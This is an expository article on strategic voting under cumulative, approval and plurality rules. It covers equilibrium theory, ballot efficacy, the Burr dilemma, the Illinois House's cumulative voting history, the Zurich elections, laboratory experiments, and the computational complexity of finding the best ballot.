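Nuñez and Laslier compare whole elections using the model in Myerson and Weber's *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (1993). Voters' beliefs about which races are close come largely from polls, which reflect how people plan to vote. In a voting equilibrium, voters cast the ballots that are best given their beliefs, and the resulting totals are consistent with those beliefs. Some voters may cast a non-extremal ballot in equilibrium, but only if they are indifferent between the extremal ballots that average to it. Those voters could instead cast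 the extremal ballots in proportions that leave every candidate's total unchanged. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from scale, therefore have equivalent equilibria. In this sense, cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to plurality, and graded voting to approval voting.

An example from Weber shows what cumulative voting inherits from plurality. Candidates D and E appeal to the same majority and F to a minority:

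| Share of voters | Value of D | Value of E | Value of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Plurality has three equilibria. In two, the whole majority votes for the same candidate, either D or E, who wins with 60 percent. In the third, each voter supports her favourite, and F wins with 40 percent to 30 percent each for D and E. D and E seem equally likely to catch F, so no supporter of either has a reason to switch. Cumulative voting has the same three equilibria. Compromise ballots don't prevent F's win in the third, because if everyone in the majority splits her points evenly between D and E, the totals are still 30, 30 and 40 percent.

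Nuñez and Laslier also show that under cumulative voting, any candidate can win in some equilibrium, except a Condorcet loser, who would lose a two-way contest against every other candidate. If voters expect a race between two particular candidates, each puts all her points on one of them, and the race happens as expected.

A strategic voter in a large single-winner election therefore gains nothing from being able to express degrees of support on a cumulative ballot, and the constraint that matters is the limit on the ballot's total. If voters can give full support to as many as v candidates, each does best to support the v candidates with the highest values, leaving out any whose value is negative. As v rises from 1 to the number of candidates, the best ballot changes from a plurality ballot to an approval ballot, whether or not the rule also allows partial support.

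### Electorates too small for the formula

These results assume that each extra point is as likely to change the outcome as the one before it. This is reasonable in a large election, where nobody can predict whether two candidates will finish two votes apart or seven. The assumption may fail in a committee, where a member may know the likely totals almost exactly.

Suppose a committee member has ten points and likes A and B equally. She knows that C is four points ahead of one of them and that the other is too far behind to win, but she doesn't know which is which. If she gives five points to each, C loses in either case. If she gives all ten to one, she has only an even chance of stopping C, and some of her points are wasted even if she guesses right.

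Nuñez and Laslier give an example with graded voting, in which seven voters grade each of three candidates, S, T and U, with 0, 1 or 2 points. A random draw breaks ties. One voter values a win by S at 6, by T at 1 and by U at 0. Before her ballot, U has 6 points, T has 5, and S has 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. She gives S 2 points, bringing S to 4, 5 or 6, and has to decide how many to give T.

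| Her grade for T | What happens | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | U wins, or ties with S if S has six | 1.00 |
| 1 | T and U tie, joined by S if S has six | 1.11 |
| 2 | T wins | 1.00 |

Her best grade for T is the middle one. One point brings him level with U, which helps her, but a second would also put him ahead of S, her favourite. *Overstating*, a working paper on the same question, adds that offering more grades barely changes who can win a small election, even though voters may use them.

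A large owner of shares or coins is in the same position as the committee member, even if thousands of others vote. An owner with a fifth of all the voting weight can change which races are close, and so can change the pivot probabilities, which are fixed in the formula.

### How many names have the most effect

In *Efficacy, power and equity under approval voting*, Fishburn and Brams (1981) calculated how much the number of names an approval voter marks affects the ballot's chance of changing the result. They defined a ballot's efficacy as the average change in the outcome when a voter casts it instead of abstaining, giving equal weight to every combination of other voters' possible ballots.

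If there are m serious candidates and a voter approves j of them, her efficacy in a large electorate is proportional to

j × (m − j).

A voter who approves j of m candidates can affect j × (m − j) two-candidate races, because a ballot makes a difference to a close race only if it supports one of the two candidates and not the other.

The effect of a ballot depends on the number of candidates the voter approves multiplied by the number the voter doesn't approve. With three candidates, this product is 2 for either one or two approvals, so they are equally effective. With four candidates, the products for one, two and three approvals are 3, 4 and 3, so two approvals have about a third more effect than one or three. With five candidates, two or three approvals have 50 percent more effect than one or four. Approving every candidate has the same effect as not voting.

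In very small groups, approving fewer candidates is more effective. Fishburn and Brams found that approving one candidate is 1.31 times as effective as approving two when there are three candidates and three other voters. Efficacy counts a win by any candidate the voter approves as a success, so higher efficacy is no reason to approve someone she dislikes.

### Does approval voting break "one person, one vote"?

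Under approval voting, a ballot can change the margin between any two candidates by at most one vote, however many names the voter marks. Suppose the candidates are A, B, C and D. A voter who approves A, B and C adds one vote to each of their margins over D and does not affect the margins among the three, so her ballot has the same effect as a single vote against D. A voter who approves only A also changes three margins, those of A over B, C and D. This is the simplest reply to the common objection that a voter who marks three names gets three votes while a voter who marks one name gets only one.

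Under approval voting, an equal right to mark names doesn't guarantee equal influence. By Fishburn and Brams's measure, voters are equally powerful when there are three candidates, whatever their preferences. With four or more, a voter who likes about half of the candidates has more power than one who likes only one or all but one.

The inequality is larger under plurality. Fishburn and Brams considered voters who divide the candidates into those they like and those they don't, with no preferences within either group. For each rule, they divided the best-placed voter's gain from voting by the worst-placed voter's gain.

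| Serious candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.29 | 2.78 |
| Plurality | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A plurality voter who likes four of five candidates can help only one of them, and much of that candidate's gain comes at the expense of the other three she likes. A voter with a single favourite gets four times as much from voting as she does. The same is true under cumulative voting, because dividing her points among the four candidates would not change her total gain. Although cumulative voting gives everyone the same number of points, it treats voters with different tastes less equally than approval voting does.

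The figures assume that every pair of candidates is equally likely to be in a close race. When polls show two front-runners, every approval ballot that supports exactly one of them counts equally in that race, however many other candidates it supports. A plurality or cumulative voter who gives everything to a trailing favourite has no effect on that race. Fishburn and Brams also report that plurality remains less equal when voters have more than two levels of preference, although the difference is smaller.

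### When a sincere approval ballot is best

An approval ballot is sincere if, whenever it supports a candidate, it also supports everyone the voter likes better. With three candidates, the best ballot is always sincere, because the voter only has to decide whether to add the middle one. With four candidates, the best ballot may be insincere. In an example from Weber, a voter thinks that a close race is equally likely to be between her first and second choices or between her third and fourth. If she values the four at 10, 7, 3 and 0, approval is worth 1.5 for her first and third choices and −1.5 for her second and fourth. She should therefore approve her first and third choices but not her second.

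A situation like this can arise if some undecided voters will support either one pair of candidates or the other. In an example from the blog post *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* (eigentaylor, 2025), three such voters will bring either A and B or C and D into a tie for first place. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, consider these cases too rare and unintuitive to matter much.

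Weber identified a condition that rules them out: if one candidate is twice as likely as another to be in a close race with a given rival, the same must be true for every other rival. Each pair's pivot probability is then proportional to the product of the two candidates' strengths as contenders, and the voter should approve every candidate she rates above the strength-weighted average. In the opening example, strengths of 1 for A and 8 each for B and C give the right probabilities. The weighted average is (10 + 8 × 7 + 8 × 0) / 17 = 3.9, well below her rating of 7 for B.

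A voter who only divides candidates into those she likes and those she doesn't has a single best ballot, whatever others do. If she has three levels of preference, several ballots may be reasonable, but all of them are sincere. Brams and Fishburn proved that none of the other unranked ballots they compared does better in either case.

Under this definition of sincerity, a voter who ranks five candidates without ties has four sincere ballots, from approving only her favourite to approving everyone but her last choice. She can therefore vote both sincerely and strategically by choosing how many candidates to approve. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, found that most forms of strategic approval voting involve approving fewer candidates, often only one. Coalitions strengthen the incentive to approve fewer.

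### When two allies share the same supporters

Approving fewer candidates can be dangerous when two candidates depend on the same voters. Nagel (2007), in *The Burr dilemma in approval voting*, named this problem after Aaron Burr, who tied with his running mate Thomas Jefferson in the presidential election of 1800. At the time, each elector voted for two people, a system Nagel treats as a variant of approval voting. Each ally wants the other's supporters to approve both of them, but wants some of his own supporters to approve only him.

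Weber's electorate shows what can go wrong. The totals, in percent, depend on what each half of the majority does:

| | E's supporters approve both | E's supporters approve only E |
|---|---|---|
| D's supporters approve both | D 60, E 60, F 40 | D 30, E 60, F 40 |
| D's supporters approve only D | D 60, E 30, F 40 | D 30, E 30, F 40 |

If only one group withholds approval from the other's candidate, its own candidate wins. If both do, F wins, although 60 percent of voters like him least. The electors of 1800 didn't split this way. *"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system*, a summary of the problem, calls the name a mistake because Jefferson and Burr still took the top two places.

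F wins only if more than two-thirds of each group withhold approval from the other group's candidate, and voters who follow the polls have a reason to stop withholding before that point. For one of D's supporters, approving E could lose her 1 in a race between D and E and gain her 9 in a race between E and F. She should withhold only if the first race is more than nine times as likely as the second. In one of the three approval voting equilibria that Weber describes, a third of each group approves both allies and all three candidates get about 40 percent, so F has a real chance of winning. In the other two, D or E wins comfortably. Plurality and cumulative voting have equilibria in which F is the only likely winner, but approval voting does not.

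Critics focus more on what happens when some voters misjudge the race. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, objects in *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) that approving a second choice can defeat a voter's first choice. In its example, seven of ten voters prefer Jill and three prefer Jack. Five of Jill's supporters also approve Jack because they dislike a third candidate, Harry. Jack's supporters would accept Jill but approve only Jack, so he wins 8 to 7.

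The five made a mistake, since Harry had no chance and Jack was Jill's only rival. FairVote argues that well-informed voters will benefit from such mistakes until everyone learns to vote for one name. But voters can make the same mistake under cumulative voting. If each voter has ten points and the same five divide theirs evenly between Jill and Jack, Jack wins by 55 to 45.

### How often a coalition could change the result

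Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, used simulations to estimate how often a group of voters could elect someone they all prefer by changing their ballots together. He assumed that a sincere approval voter supports every candidate she values above her average. He then checked whether any losing candidate would win if everyone who preferred him to the winner approved only him. One of his sources was the American National Election Studies, which asked people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. These are the percentages of contests built from those ratings in which a coalition could succeed:

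| Candidates | Approval voting | Plurality | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.8 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 78.6 | 50.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 62.3 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 88.2 | 69.6 | 22.1 |

In an instant runoff, voters rank the candidates, and the count eliminates the weakest one at a time. Green-Armytage didn't test cumulative voting.

He also looked separately at compromising, in which voters raise their support for a candidate to help him win, and burying, in which they lower their support for the leading candidate. In the three-candidate contests, compromising could work in 22 percent of cases under approval voting and 29 percent under plurality. Burying could work in about half of the cases under approval voting and never under plurality. Approval voters therefore have less reason than plurality voters to compromise, but much more reason to withdraw support from an acceptable second choice.

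Brams and Sanver defend approval voting by asking whether any set of sincere ballots produces a result that no coalition can improve on for all its members. They proved that such ballots exist for an untied winner exactly when that candidate would beat every other candidate in a two-way contest (a Condorcet winner).

In one example, three voters rank the candidates W, X, Y, Z, two rank them X, Y, W, Z, and two rank them Z, X, Y, W. X is the Condorcet winner. If each voter approves X and every candidate they prefer to X, X gets seven votes, W three and Z two. The three voters who prefer W to X can't change the result, because the other four approve X and not W. The same proof works for any number of voters, because only a minority prefers any given rival to the Condorcet winner, and the majority approves the Condorcet winner but not that rival.

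The two results are compatible because they start from different ballots. In Weber's electorate, everyone in the majority rates both D and E above average, so D and E tie at 60 percent. If the tie-break favours E, D's supporters can make D the winner by withdrawing their approval of E. Green-Armytage counts this as successful manipulation, although by Brams and Sanver's definition D's supporters voted sincerely both before and after the change. Green-Armytage's figures measure how often one set of sincere ballots is vulnerable to manipulation, assuming that the coalition knows everyone's preferences and no other voters respond. Brams and Sanver show that a stable set exists whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but not that voters will find it.

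Voters may also settle on a much worse result. In another of Brams and Sanver's examples, three of seven voters approve only one candidate, whom the other four rank last. Those four have different favourites, and each approves only their own. The candidate they rank last wins with three votes although he is the Condorcet loser, and none of the four can prevent this by changing only their own ballot.

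Green-Armytage notes that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, a stable result exists under plurality and several other rules, as well as under approval voting. Approval voting also lets voters reach that result without abandoning their favourites. In the seven-voter example, Z's two supporters can approve both Z and X. To elect X, they would have to give up Z under plurality, or move more than half of their points from Z to X under cumulative voting.

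There is limited evidence on how often voters exploit these opportunities. *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) cites a laboratory experiment by Bassi with New York University students, which suggested that plurality was less manipulable than approval voting and produced better results for the group. Each election in the experiment had only five voters and four candidates, so it was more like a committee vote than a public election.

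Strategic voting can sometimes improve the result. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) describes simulations by Lehtinen that measured the share of elections won by the candidate with the highest total value to voters. Strategic voting could raise this share from about 35 percent to as much as 95 percent under plurality, but it made very little difference under approval voting.

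*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) cites estimates from real elections that roughly 35 percent of British voters and 63 to 85 percent of Japanese voters were strategic. It found almost no comparable research on approval voting outside the laboratory, although Fargo and St. Louis had already used approval ballots in city elections.

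## Spreading, concentrating and coordinating votes when several seats are filled

When several seats are open, a group of voters has to agree on how many candidates to support as well as which ones. Under cumulative voting, a group that supports too many or too few candidates can win fewer seats than its share of the votes could have guaranteed.

On the five-seat board, suppose again that the majority has 60 units of voting weight and the minority has 40. The majority has enough to win three seats. But if it tries to win all five by spreading its units evenly, each of its candidates gets only 12. The minority can then take control of the board by giving three candidates 13.3 units each.

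The table shows what happens with other choices, if each side divides its weight evenly. The majority's seats come first.

| | Minority supports 2 | Minority supports 3 | Minority supports 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority supports 3 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| Majority supports 4 | 3–2 | 4–1 | 4–1 |
| Majority supports 5 | 3–2 | 2–3 | 5–0 |

The majority is sure of three seats if it supports three candidates, and the minority is sure of two if it supports two. Any other choice in the table relies on the other side making a mistake. A majority that supports five candidates wins the whole board if the minority supports four, because 12 beats 10, but loses control if the minority supports three.

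Under approval voting without a cap, the majority loses no votes by spreading its support, because each of its five candidates still gets all 60 votes. But if its voters approve only three candidates, they leave two seats to the minority. A party leader should therefore tell supporters to mark a full slate under approval voting and to leave some names off under cumulative voting.

### How Illinois parties chose the number of candidates

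Illinois adopted cumulative voting for its House of Representatives in its 1870 constitution, and voters abolished the system in 1980. Each district had three seats and each voter had three votes. Arthur Telcser, a state representative who defended the system in 1976, explained that a voter could give all three votes to one candidate, one and a half to each of two, or one to each of three.

With three seats, the thresholds for winning one, two and three seats are 25, 50 and 75 percent. Suppose two parties split a district's vote 58 to 42. If the larger party nominates two candidates, each gets 29 percent and both win. If it nominates three, each gets 19.3 percent, and the smaller party can win two of the three seats by nominating two candidates, who get 21 percent each.

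In a district that divides 66 to 34, a third nominee is less risky for the larger party. Its three candidates get 22 percent each and win every seat if the second party nominates two candidates, who get 17 percent each. But the second party can secure one seat by nominating only one candidate. In any district where the larger party has between 50 and 75 percent, the cautious choice is two nominees for the larger party and one for the smaller. That leaves three candidates for three seats, so all three win however people vote.

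Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970* reports that 55 percent of the 510 Illinois House contests from 1916 to 1934 offered voters no choice. Its notes report that more than two-fifths of districts still had no competition in the 1960s. A state agency's pamphlet in the 1930s defended the parties' limits on nominations, arguing that some limit was "practically indispensable to the working of the system". The state's supreme court allowed party committees to set such limits but required cumulative voting in primaries as well, and much of the competition therefore moved to the primaries.

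The parties were even more cautious than the thresholds required. Sawyer and MacRae (1962) found in *Game Theory and Cumulative Voting in Illinois* that the majority party in a district rarely nominated three candidates, even where it could probably have won all three seats. The incumbents' interests may explain part of this. In a district where a party has 78 percent of the vote, two nominees get 39 percent each. Adding a third reduces that to 26 percent each, which is still enough to win every seat but leaves the two incumbents a much smaller margin in a bad year.

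A party has to choose the right number of nominees, and its supporters have to divide their votes evenly among them. Sawyer and MacRae documented even splits among a party's candidates, as did Goldburg (1994), who returned to the Illinois elections three decades later. An even split is easy for a voter who likes both of her party's nominees equally, since she can give 1.5 votes to each. It's harder if one nominee is much more popular. Peoria, which uses cumulative voting for its city council, avoids the problem on each ballot by dividing a voter's votes equally among the names she marks.

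Opponents of the system complained that the second party could win a seat with less than a third of the vote, and that it occasionally won two. The rule is intended to let a party win a seat with less than a third, since the threshold is a quarter. The second party won two seats when the larger party mistakenly spread its votes too thinly or too unevenly, as in the 58–42 example.

Despite these occasional mistakes, the House reflected the strength of the two parties fairly closely. Between 1920 and 1968, leaving out the unusual statewide election of 1964, the Republican share of House seats ranged from 43 to 62 percent, while the party's share of the presidential vote ranged from 39 to 67 percent. The Republican share of the state's delegation to Congress, elected from single-member districts, ranged from 22 to 89 percent. Part of the House's stability came from the nominations, because a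 district with two nominees from one party and one from the other would elect all three however many votes changed sides.

The delegates who proposed cumulative voting in Illinois wanted to give each party seats in the part of the state where it was weak. In 1867, five of the 25 Democrats in the state House came from northern Illinois. After the first election under the new rule, 36 of the 67 Democrats did. Smaller parties gained much less. In 1906, the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together won 15 percent of the votes but only three seats, less than 2 percent of the House.

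The 1970 constitution forbade parties to nominate fewer than two candidates in a district, in an attempt to restore competition. This shifted the task of concentrating votes from party leaders to voters. In a district that divided 66 to 34, the smaller party could no longer protect its seat by running one candidate. If the larger party ran three, the smaller party's supporters had to concentrate their votes on one of their two nominees or risk winning no seat.

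Parties in English school board elections faced the same problem on a larger scale. In Birmingham's first board election in 1870, the Liberals ran fifteen candidates for fifteen seats, and only six won. To be sure of winning all fifteen, they would have needed almost 94 percent of the votes. In 1873 they ran eight candidates, just enough for a majority, and all eight won. Party leaders elsewhere also learned quickly from nominating too many or too few candidates, and they gave supporters detailed instructions on how to divide their votes.

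### The contest for the last seat

A single voter in a large electorate can't decide how many candidates her side supports, but she still has to choose how to cast her own ballot. When several seats are filled, her vote can change the result only if candidates are nearly tied for the last seat. If two candidates are nearly tied for first place on a board of five, for example, both win anyway.

In *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting*, Laslier and Van der Straeten (2016) model an approval voter who knows roughly how everyone else will vote, but each vote has a tiny chance, ε, of being misrecorded. A tie between two candidates who are d votes apart then requires at least d errors, so its probability is roughly proportional to ε^d. When ε is very small, a tie between candidates 100 votes apart is far more likely than one between candidates 200 votes apart. The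 voter can therefore consider only the closest relevant race for each candidate.

For n seats, the two critical candidates are the weakest winner, whom a voter expects to finish in place n, and the strongest loser, whom she expects to finish in place n+1. An expected winner who loses his seat will most likely lose it to the strongest loser, and an expected loser who gains a seat will most likely take it from the weakest winner. So she should approve an expected winner if she prefers him to the strongest loser, and an expected loser if she prefers him to the weakest winner.

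This can lead her to drop a candidate she likes. Suppose there are two seats and she expects A and B to win.

| Candidate | Expected place | Value to her | Most likely rival for a seat | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | C | Yes |
| B | 2 | 10 | C | Yes |
| C | 3 | 0 | B | No |
| D | 4 | 8 | B | No |

Her ballot isn't sincere, because she approves A but not D, whom she likes twice as much. A vote for A would matter only if A were about to lose his seat to C, the candidate she likes least. A vote for D would matter only if D were about to take the seat of B, her favourite.

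Laslier and Van der Straeten proved that a voter's best ballot can be insincere whenever there are at least two seats and at least two more candidates than seats. With one seat, the best ballot in their model is always sincere because the voter compares almost every candidate with the same one, the expected winner. With several seats, she compares expected winners with one candidate and expected losers with another.

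The rule does not depend on how much she prefers one candidate to another, because one tie is overwhelmingly more likely than the rest in the model. If A and B were almost level, D might replace either of them. She would then have to weigh a possible gain of 4 from replacing A against a possible loss of 2 from replacing B, as in the formula for a single seat. The simple rule works best when the expected places are clear and the gaps between candidates are unequal.

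If every voter follows the rule and expectations prove correct, more than half the voters approve of each winner and fewer than half approve of each loser. Any Condorcet winner is always elected. But when each party runs as many candidates as there are seats and voters care mainly about party, the party that a majority prefers wins every seat. Laslier and Van der Straeten acknowledge that approval voting may represent the electorate poorly here, although it prevents a party from being hurt by running two similar candidates for a single seat.

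Expectations can also influence who wins. In one of their examples, there are two seats, and majorities prefer A to everyone else, B to both C and D, and C to D. If voters expect A and B to win, they do. But suppose voters expect C and A to win, with D in third place. They compare C with D, and a majority prefers C. They compare B with A, and a majority prefers A. C therefore wins a seat and B does not, as voters expected, even though a majority prefers B to C.

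### Approval ballots in Zurich

The canton of Zurich elects its seven-member government with ballots that allow up to seven approvals. Laslier and Van der Straeten tested their theory on the April 2011 election, which had nine official candidates, using a survey in which 502 voters reported their votes and rated each candidate from 0 to 10. They treated the final result as what voters had expected. Graf took the seventh seat, 2,328 votes ahead of Hollenstein, so the theory predicts that voters would approve each of the other winners they preferred to Hollenstein, and would approve Ingold, who came ninth, if they preferred her to Graf.

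The theory correctly predicted 69 percent of the 4,518 decisions on whether to approve a candidate, with rates between 59 and 78 percent for individual candidates. It predicted an average of 4.23 approvals per ballot, close to the 4.39 that voters reported. But it predicted that 12.3 percent of voters would approve seven candidates, and almost twice as many did. Laslier and Van der Straeten estimate that about a tenth of the electorate approved seven candidates simply because there were seven seats.

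The 69 percent is only moderate evidence that voters were thinking about the last seat, because someone who approved everyone she rated highly would often have marked the same names as a strategic voter. Other research suggests that many approval voters use simpler methods. *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2019) describes an analysis of professional societies' elections, which concluded that many members used a "plurality heuristic", though not necessarily for strategic reasons.

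### Where to put the next cumulative vote

A cap on approvals forces voters to set priorities. Laslier and Van der Straeten show that a voter should then start with the candidates closest to winning or losing a seat and work outward until she runs out of votes. In Zurich, she would first choose between Graf and Hollenstein. She would then consider Aeppli, who finished 2,657 votes ahead of Hollenstein. The last candidate she would consider is Ingold, who finished 51,819 votes behind Graf. She would rarely run out with seven votes for nine candidates, but if she had only one vote, she would have to use it on Graf or Hollenstein, even if she ranked both near the bottom.

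The same reasoning applies to a cumulative voter with seven votes. Each vote she gives to a favourite who is certain to win is one fewer she can use in the contest between Graf and Hollenstein. As in a single-winner election, her second vote is worth most on the same candidate as her first, so she gives all seven to whichever of the two she prefers.

A whole bloc can't follow this advice, because it has enough votes to change which race is closest. Suppose there are three seats, and a party with 58 percent of the votes has two candidates, at 40 and 18 percent. The other party's two candidates, at 22 and 20 percent, both win seats. The larger party could win two seats instead of one by moving just over two points from its first candidate to its second. But if more than 20 points move, the first candidate falls below 20 percent and loses her seat, which would happen if all her supporters read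 the same poll and switched to save the second.

A leader who controlled all 58 points would move them one at a time to the weaker candidate until both had 29. This is why an individual should concentrate her votes, while a bloc should spread its votes evenly over the right number of candidates. Written instructions help a bloc do this, either by assigning different votes to different supporters or by having them all divide their votes equally.

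A low cap can also keep a popular newcomer out. In an example from Laslier and Van der Straeten, 85 voters fill two seats from four candidates, and most use two votes on the candidates in contention. Then a fifth candidate enters, and every voter likes the newcomer best. If the cap stays at two and voters expect the newcomer to lose, only ten have an unused vote, so the newcomer gets at most ten votes, while the winners get 55 and 45. No voter has a reason to switch alone, because the newcomer is too far behind.

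Without a cap on approvals, every voter would approve the newcomer, since doing so would not take a vote away from any other candidate they support, and the newcomer would win with 85 votes. Under cumulative voting, the newcomer could also lose despite being everyone's favourite, because each vote for the newcomer would leave a voter with one fewer to use in a contest that voters consider close.

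### Two seats and a divided majority in the laboratory

Gerber, Morton and Rietz (1998), in *Minority Representation in Multimember Districts*, tested how a group divides its votes in elections with two seats, two majority candidates and one minority candidate. They compared cumulative voting with straight voting, their name for a form of block voting. According to Hizen, Inukai and Kurosaka (2010), in *Duverger's Law in the Laboratory*, the experiment used the same payoff structure as a study from 1993, which had 14 voters in three groups. The payoffs from that study, in dollars, were:

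| Winner | Orange (4 voters) | Green (4 voters) | Blue (6 voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

Orange and Green together form a majority that prefers both A and B to C. With two seats under block voting, they can elect both if all their voters support both. A and B then get eight votes each and C gets six. If each majority voter supports only her favourite, A and B get four each, and C comes first. To keep C from winning a seat, at least three of the four voters in each of the two groups must support both A and B.

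An Orange voter has some reason to leave B off her ballot, because B may compete with A for the second seat. If payoffs from the two winners add up, voting for B gains her 0.70 if it puts B ahead of C and loses her 0.30 if it puts B ahead of A. She should leave B off only if a close race for the second seat is more than 7/3 times as likely to be between A and B as between B and C.

Under cumulative voting, Blue can win a seat even if the majority makes no mistakes. Blue's six voters have 12 votes and can give them all to C. The majority has 16 votes, so A and B get only eight each if it supports them equally. C wins easily because Blue's 43 percent of the weight is well above the threshold for winning one of two seats.

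Gerber and colleagues' results followed this pattern. Minority candidates won significantly more seats under cumulative voting than under straight voting. But when minority voters saw a large difference between the two majority candidates, they were more likely to split their votes between C and the majority candidate they preferred, and C won fewer seats. In the example, C would lose to an evenly divided majority if five of the six Blue voters each gave one of their two votes to A.

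Cumulative voting's advantage for a minority therefore depends on its members caring more about their own candidate than about which of the others wins. It also depends on turnout, which *Minority turnout and representation under cumulative voting* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2023) isolated in a later experiment. The three-candidate design leaves out the parties' hardest decision, which is how many candidates to nominate.

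Hizen and colleagues tested whether voters could concentrate their support without parties to guide them. They used the single non-transferable vote, which has the same effect as a fully concentrated cumulative ballot. Twenty participants at a time formed four groups of five, and each group had a different favourite among four alternatives. Participants received 30, 20, 10 or 0 yen depending on which alternative won, or the sum of two such amounts when two won. Voting cost 5 yen, and participants could abstain.

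In theory, when n seats are filled, strategic voters should concentrate their votes on n+1 candidates, the expected winners and one serious challenger. Hizen and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 160 participants, who played 40 rounds with one seat and 40 with two. Votes concentrated on fewer candidates with one seat than with two. Whether the number was close to n+1 depended on how the researchers measured it, and results also differed between groups.

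They had found less concentration in an earlier experiment, where voting was free and abstention impossible. They suggest that participants may have stayed with a losing favourite because voting for it cost them nothing, even when their vote could not change the result. Public elections are closer to that earlier design once a voter has reached the polling station, so parties competing under cumulative voting have good reason to limit their nominations instead of relying on supporters to abandon weak candidates.

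### How hard it is to compute the best ballot

No reasonable voting rule is immune to strategic voting, so computer scientists have asked whether finding the best strategic ballot might be too difficult. Meir, Procaccia and colleagues studied this question for four rules in *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (2008). They assumed that a voter knows everyone else's ballot and assigns a numerical value to each candidate. She wants to know whether she can cast a ballot that elects winners whose total value to her meets a given target.

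Under approval voting, block voting and the single non-transferable vote, a computer can quickly find a voter's best ballot however many candidates there are. One ballot can add at most one vote to a candidate's total, so it can change the result only for candidates at the edge of winning. The voter supports the candidates she values most among those level at that edge, up to the number of seats still open. She can give any remaining votes to candidates who are certain to win.

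Under cumulative voting, a voter can help one candidate close a larger gap than under approval voting, but every point she gives that candidate is one she can't give to the others. Suppose she has ten points, and the three current winners have 100 points each and are of no value to her. Ties go against her, so a candidate needs 101 points to replace one of them.

| Candidate | Current points | Points needed | Value to her |
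|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 6 | 9 |
| Q | 96 | 5 | 7 |
| R | 96 | 5 | 6 |

She does better to elect Q and R, for a total value of 13, than to elect P. P is the most valuable candidate and gives her the most value per point, but electing P leaves her with four points, too few to elect anyone else. To find the best choice, she has to compare combinations of candidates.

This is the knapsack problem, in which somebody chooses items of different weights and values to fill a bag of limited capacity. Meir and colleagues show that any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a cumulative election, with points in place of weight. The fixed total of points therefore makes the voter's problem NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

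This difficulty disappears if a voter only wants to elect as many acceptable candidates as possible, or to elect or defeat one particular candidate. Candidates then differ only in how many points they need, so she can start with those who need the fewest. Meir and colleagues show that even a coalition can do this quickly if its members agree on which candidates are acceptable, because they can pool their points. Coalitions whose members have different interests may face harder problems, even under simpler rules. Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier found in *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (2018) that under block voting, the problem can become intractable when a coalition judges a result by how well it serves its least satisfied member.

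Meir and colleagues also considered an official who tries to change the result by adding or removing candidates. The official's problem is easy to compute under approval voting, because a new candidate doesn't change how many approvals the others receive. It is NP-complete for block voting and the single non-transferable vote, since a new candidate can take votes from several others. They could not define the problem for cumulative voting, because a ballot that divides ten points among four candidates doesn't show how the voter would divide them among five.

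When the official can add or remove voters instead, the problem becomes easy under the single non-transferable vote but is NP-complete under the other three rules, even if the official only wants to get one candidate elected. None of the four rules is the hardest to manipulate in every way.

Although the problem is NP-complete, a computer can solve it for elections of ordinary size. With 20 candidates and five seats, there are only 15,504 possible boards. The computer can work out how many points the voter would need to elect each one, then choose the best board she has enough points to elect. Meir and colleagues note that even with many more candidates, the problem is easy to solve unless the number of points is extremely large. A voter with three votes, as on an Illinois ballot, can try every division by hand.

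Large cases may be easy too, because a problem can be NP-complete even if only some of its cases are hard. Meir and colleagues cite several studies that found such voting problems easy in typical cases. They consider that research inconclusive, however, and still value worst-case hardness for comparing rules.

Lack of information is a more serious obstacle for most voters. The calculation requires a voter to know every other ballot before she casts her own. In a public election she has at best a poll, with an error much larger than the few votes that might decide the last seat. A coin owner who can read the current totals on a blockchain has almost all the information she needs, and her computer can do the calculation.

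## Minority representation in public elections

Many American towns elect their councils at large, usually by block voting, so every voter votes on every seat. If a town votes along racial lines and the majority supports a full slate, each of the majority's candidates gets more votes than any of the minority's, and the majority wins every seat. The same happens under approval voting with no cap on approvals if each group approves only its own candidates. Cumulative voting prevents the sweep if the minority concentrates its votes and its share of voters is above the threshold of exclusion, which is 16.7 percent for five seats.

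In two-seat state legislative districts, block voting usually gives both seats to the same party. Gregor (2013), in *The Optimal Ballot Structure for Double-Member Districts*, found that the parties split the seats in only 55 of 256 such districts between 2010 and 2012. In each of the 40 New Jersey districts, one party won both seats. Block voting isn't responsible for all of these sweeps, because even under cumulative voting a party with less than a third of the vote isn't guaranteed one of two seats.

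There is less evidence on approval voting with several seats, but it can produce the same result. *The vote Package* (2021), a guide to vote-counting software, describes an approval election for the council of the Royal Statistical Society in which every member of the most popular slate won a seat.

### Why courts turned to cumulative voting

The number of Black elected officials in the United States fell sharply at the start of the twentieth century. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, attribute the decline partly to the disenfranchisement of Black voters and partly to a shift towards multi-member districts. These districts weakened party machines and made gerrymandering harder, but under block voting they let a narrow majority win every seat.

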